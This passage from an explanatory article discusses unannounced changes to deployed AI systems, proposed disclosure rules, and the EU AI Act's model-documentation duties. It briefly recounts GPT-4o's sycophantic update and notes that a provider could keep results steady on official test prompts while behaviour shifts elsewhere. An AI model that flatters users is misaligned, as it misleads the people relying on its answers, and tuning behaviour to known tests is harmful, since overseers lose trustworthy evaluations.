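- A measurable shift in its responses to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter or the router would require a dated public record within a set time.

The last rule would probably help users most, because it would have covered several changes that outsiders couldn't identify, such as the word limit in Claude Code's system prompt. The other two need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They recognise that a company could keep results steady on the official prompts while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly. They also want legal protection for researchers who test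 models in good faith.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act already requires some record-keeping when a model changes. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, providers of general-purpose models must write documentation, keep it up to date, and supply it to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model.

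Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, or they may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to begin a year later.

Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories update their model documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep earlier documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of the code's template, includes a unique identifier for the model, a list of its public versions and evidence of its authenticity. These details are close to what a developer would need to match test results to a version.

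Most users will never see this documentation. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, companies that build on the model should get the information meant for them without having to ask, while authorities get theirs only on request. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds in *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* that providers have 14 days to answer such a company's request and don't have to publish the documentation. A provider could therefore record an update correctly without telling the people who use its chatbot.

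The code also has a safety chapter for the models that pose the greatest risks, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), whose signatories recognise that evaluation must continue throughout a model's life. But the chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems, and a change to a system prompt or a router may not change the model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the European rules also rely on terms such as "material" change without making clear when a provider must disclose something or retest. The Commission has given a numerical guideline based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training.

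### Why providers make unannounced changes

Some changes can't wait for a notice period. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the same night it recognised the model's sycophancy, and waiting two weeks to warn developers would have left the faulty version in use. In such cases, the company can still publish a dated notice soon afterwards.

Companies may also think a change is too small to mention, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update. That case shows why a company's judgment of what is minor isn't a safe guide to what it should announce. A brief entry in a public log would have taken little effort and given users a date to connect with the change they noticed.

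In other cases, the company doesn't know that anything has changed. Anthropic took weeks to find the server faults of 2025, so no disclosure rule could have made it announce them on the first day, and users would still have needed their own tests.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter rules because of the cost of compliance, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. This is their inference, not something the providers told them. These burdens are real, particularly if every small adjustment requires a new evaluation, but they are a much better argument against repeated testing than against recording a date. Security is also a reasonable concern, since a detailed description of a new safety filter could help people get around it. A provider could leave those details out of a notice and still state which system changed and when, which is enough for users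 to know that older results may no longer apply.
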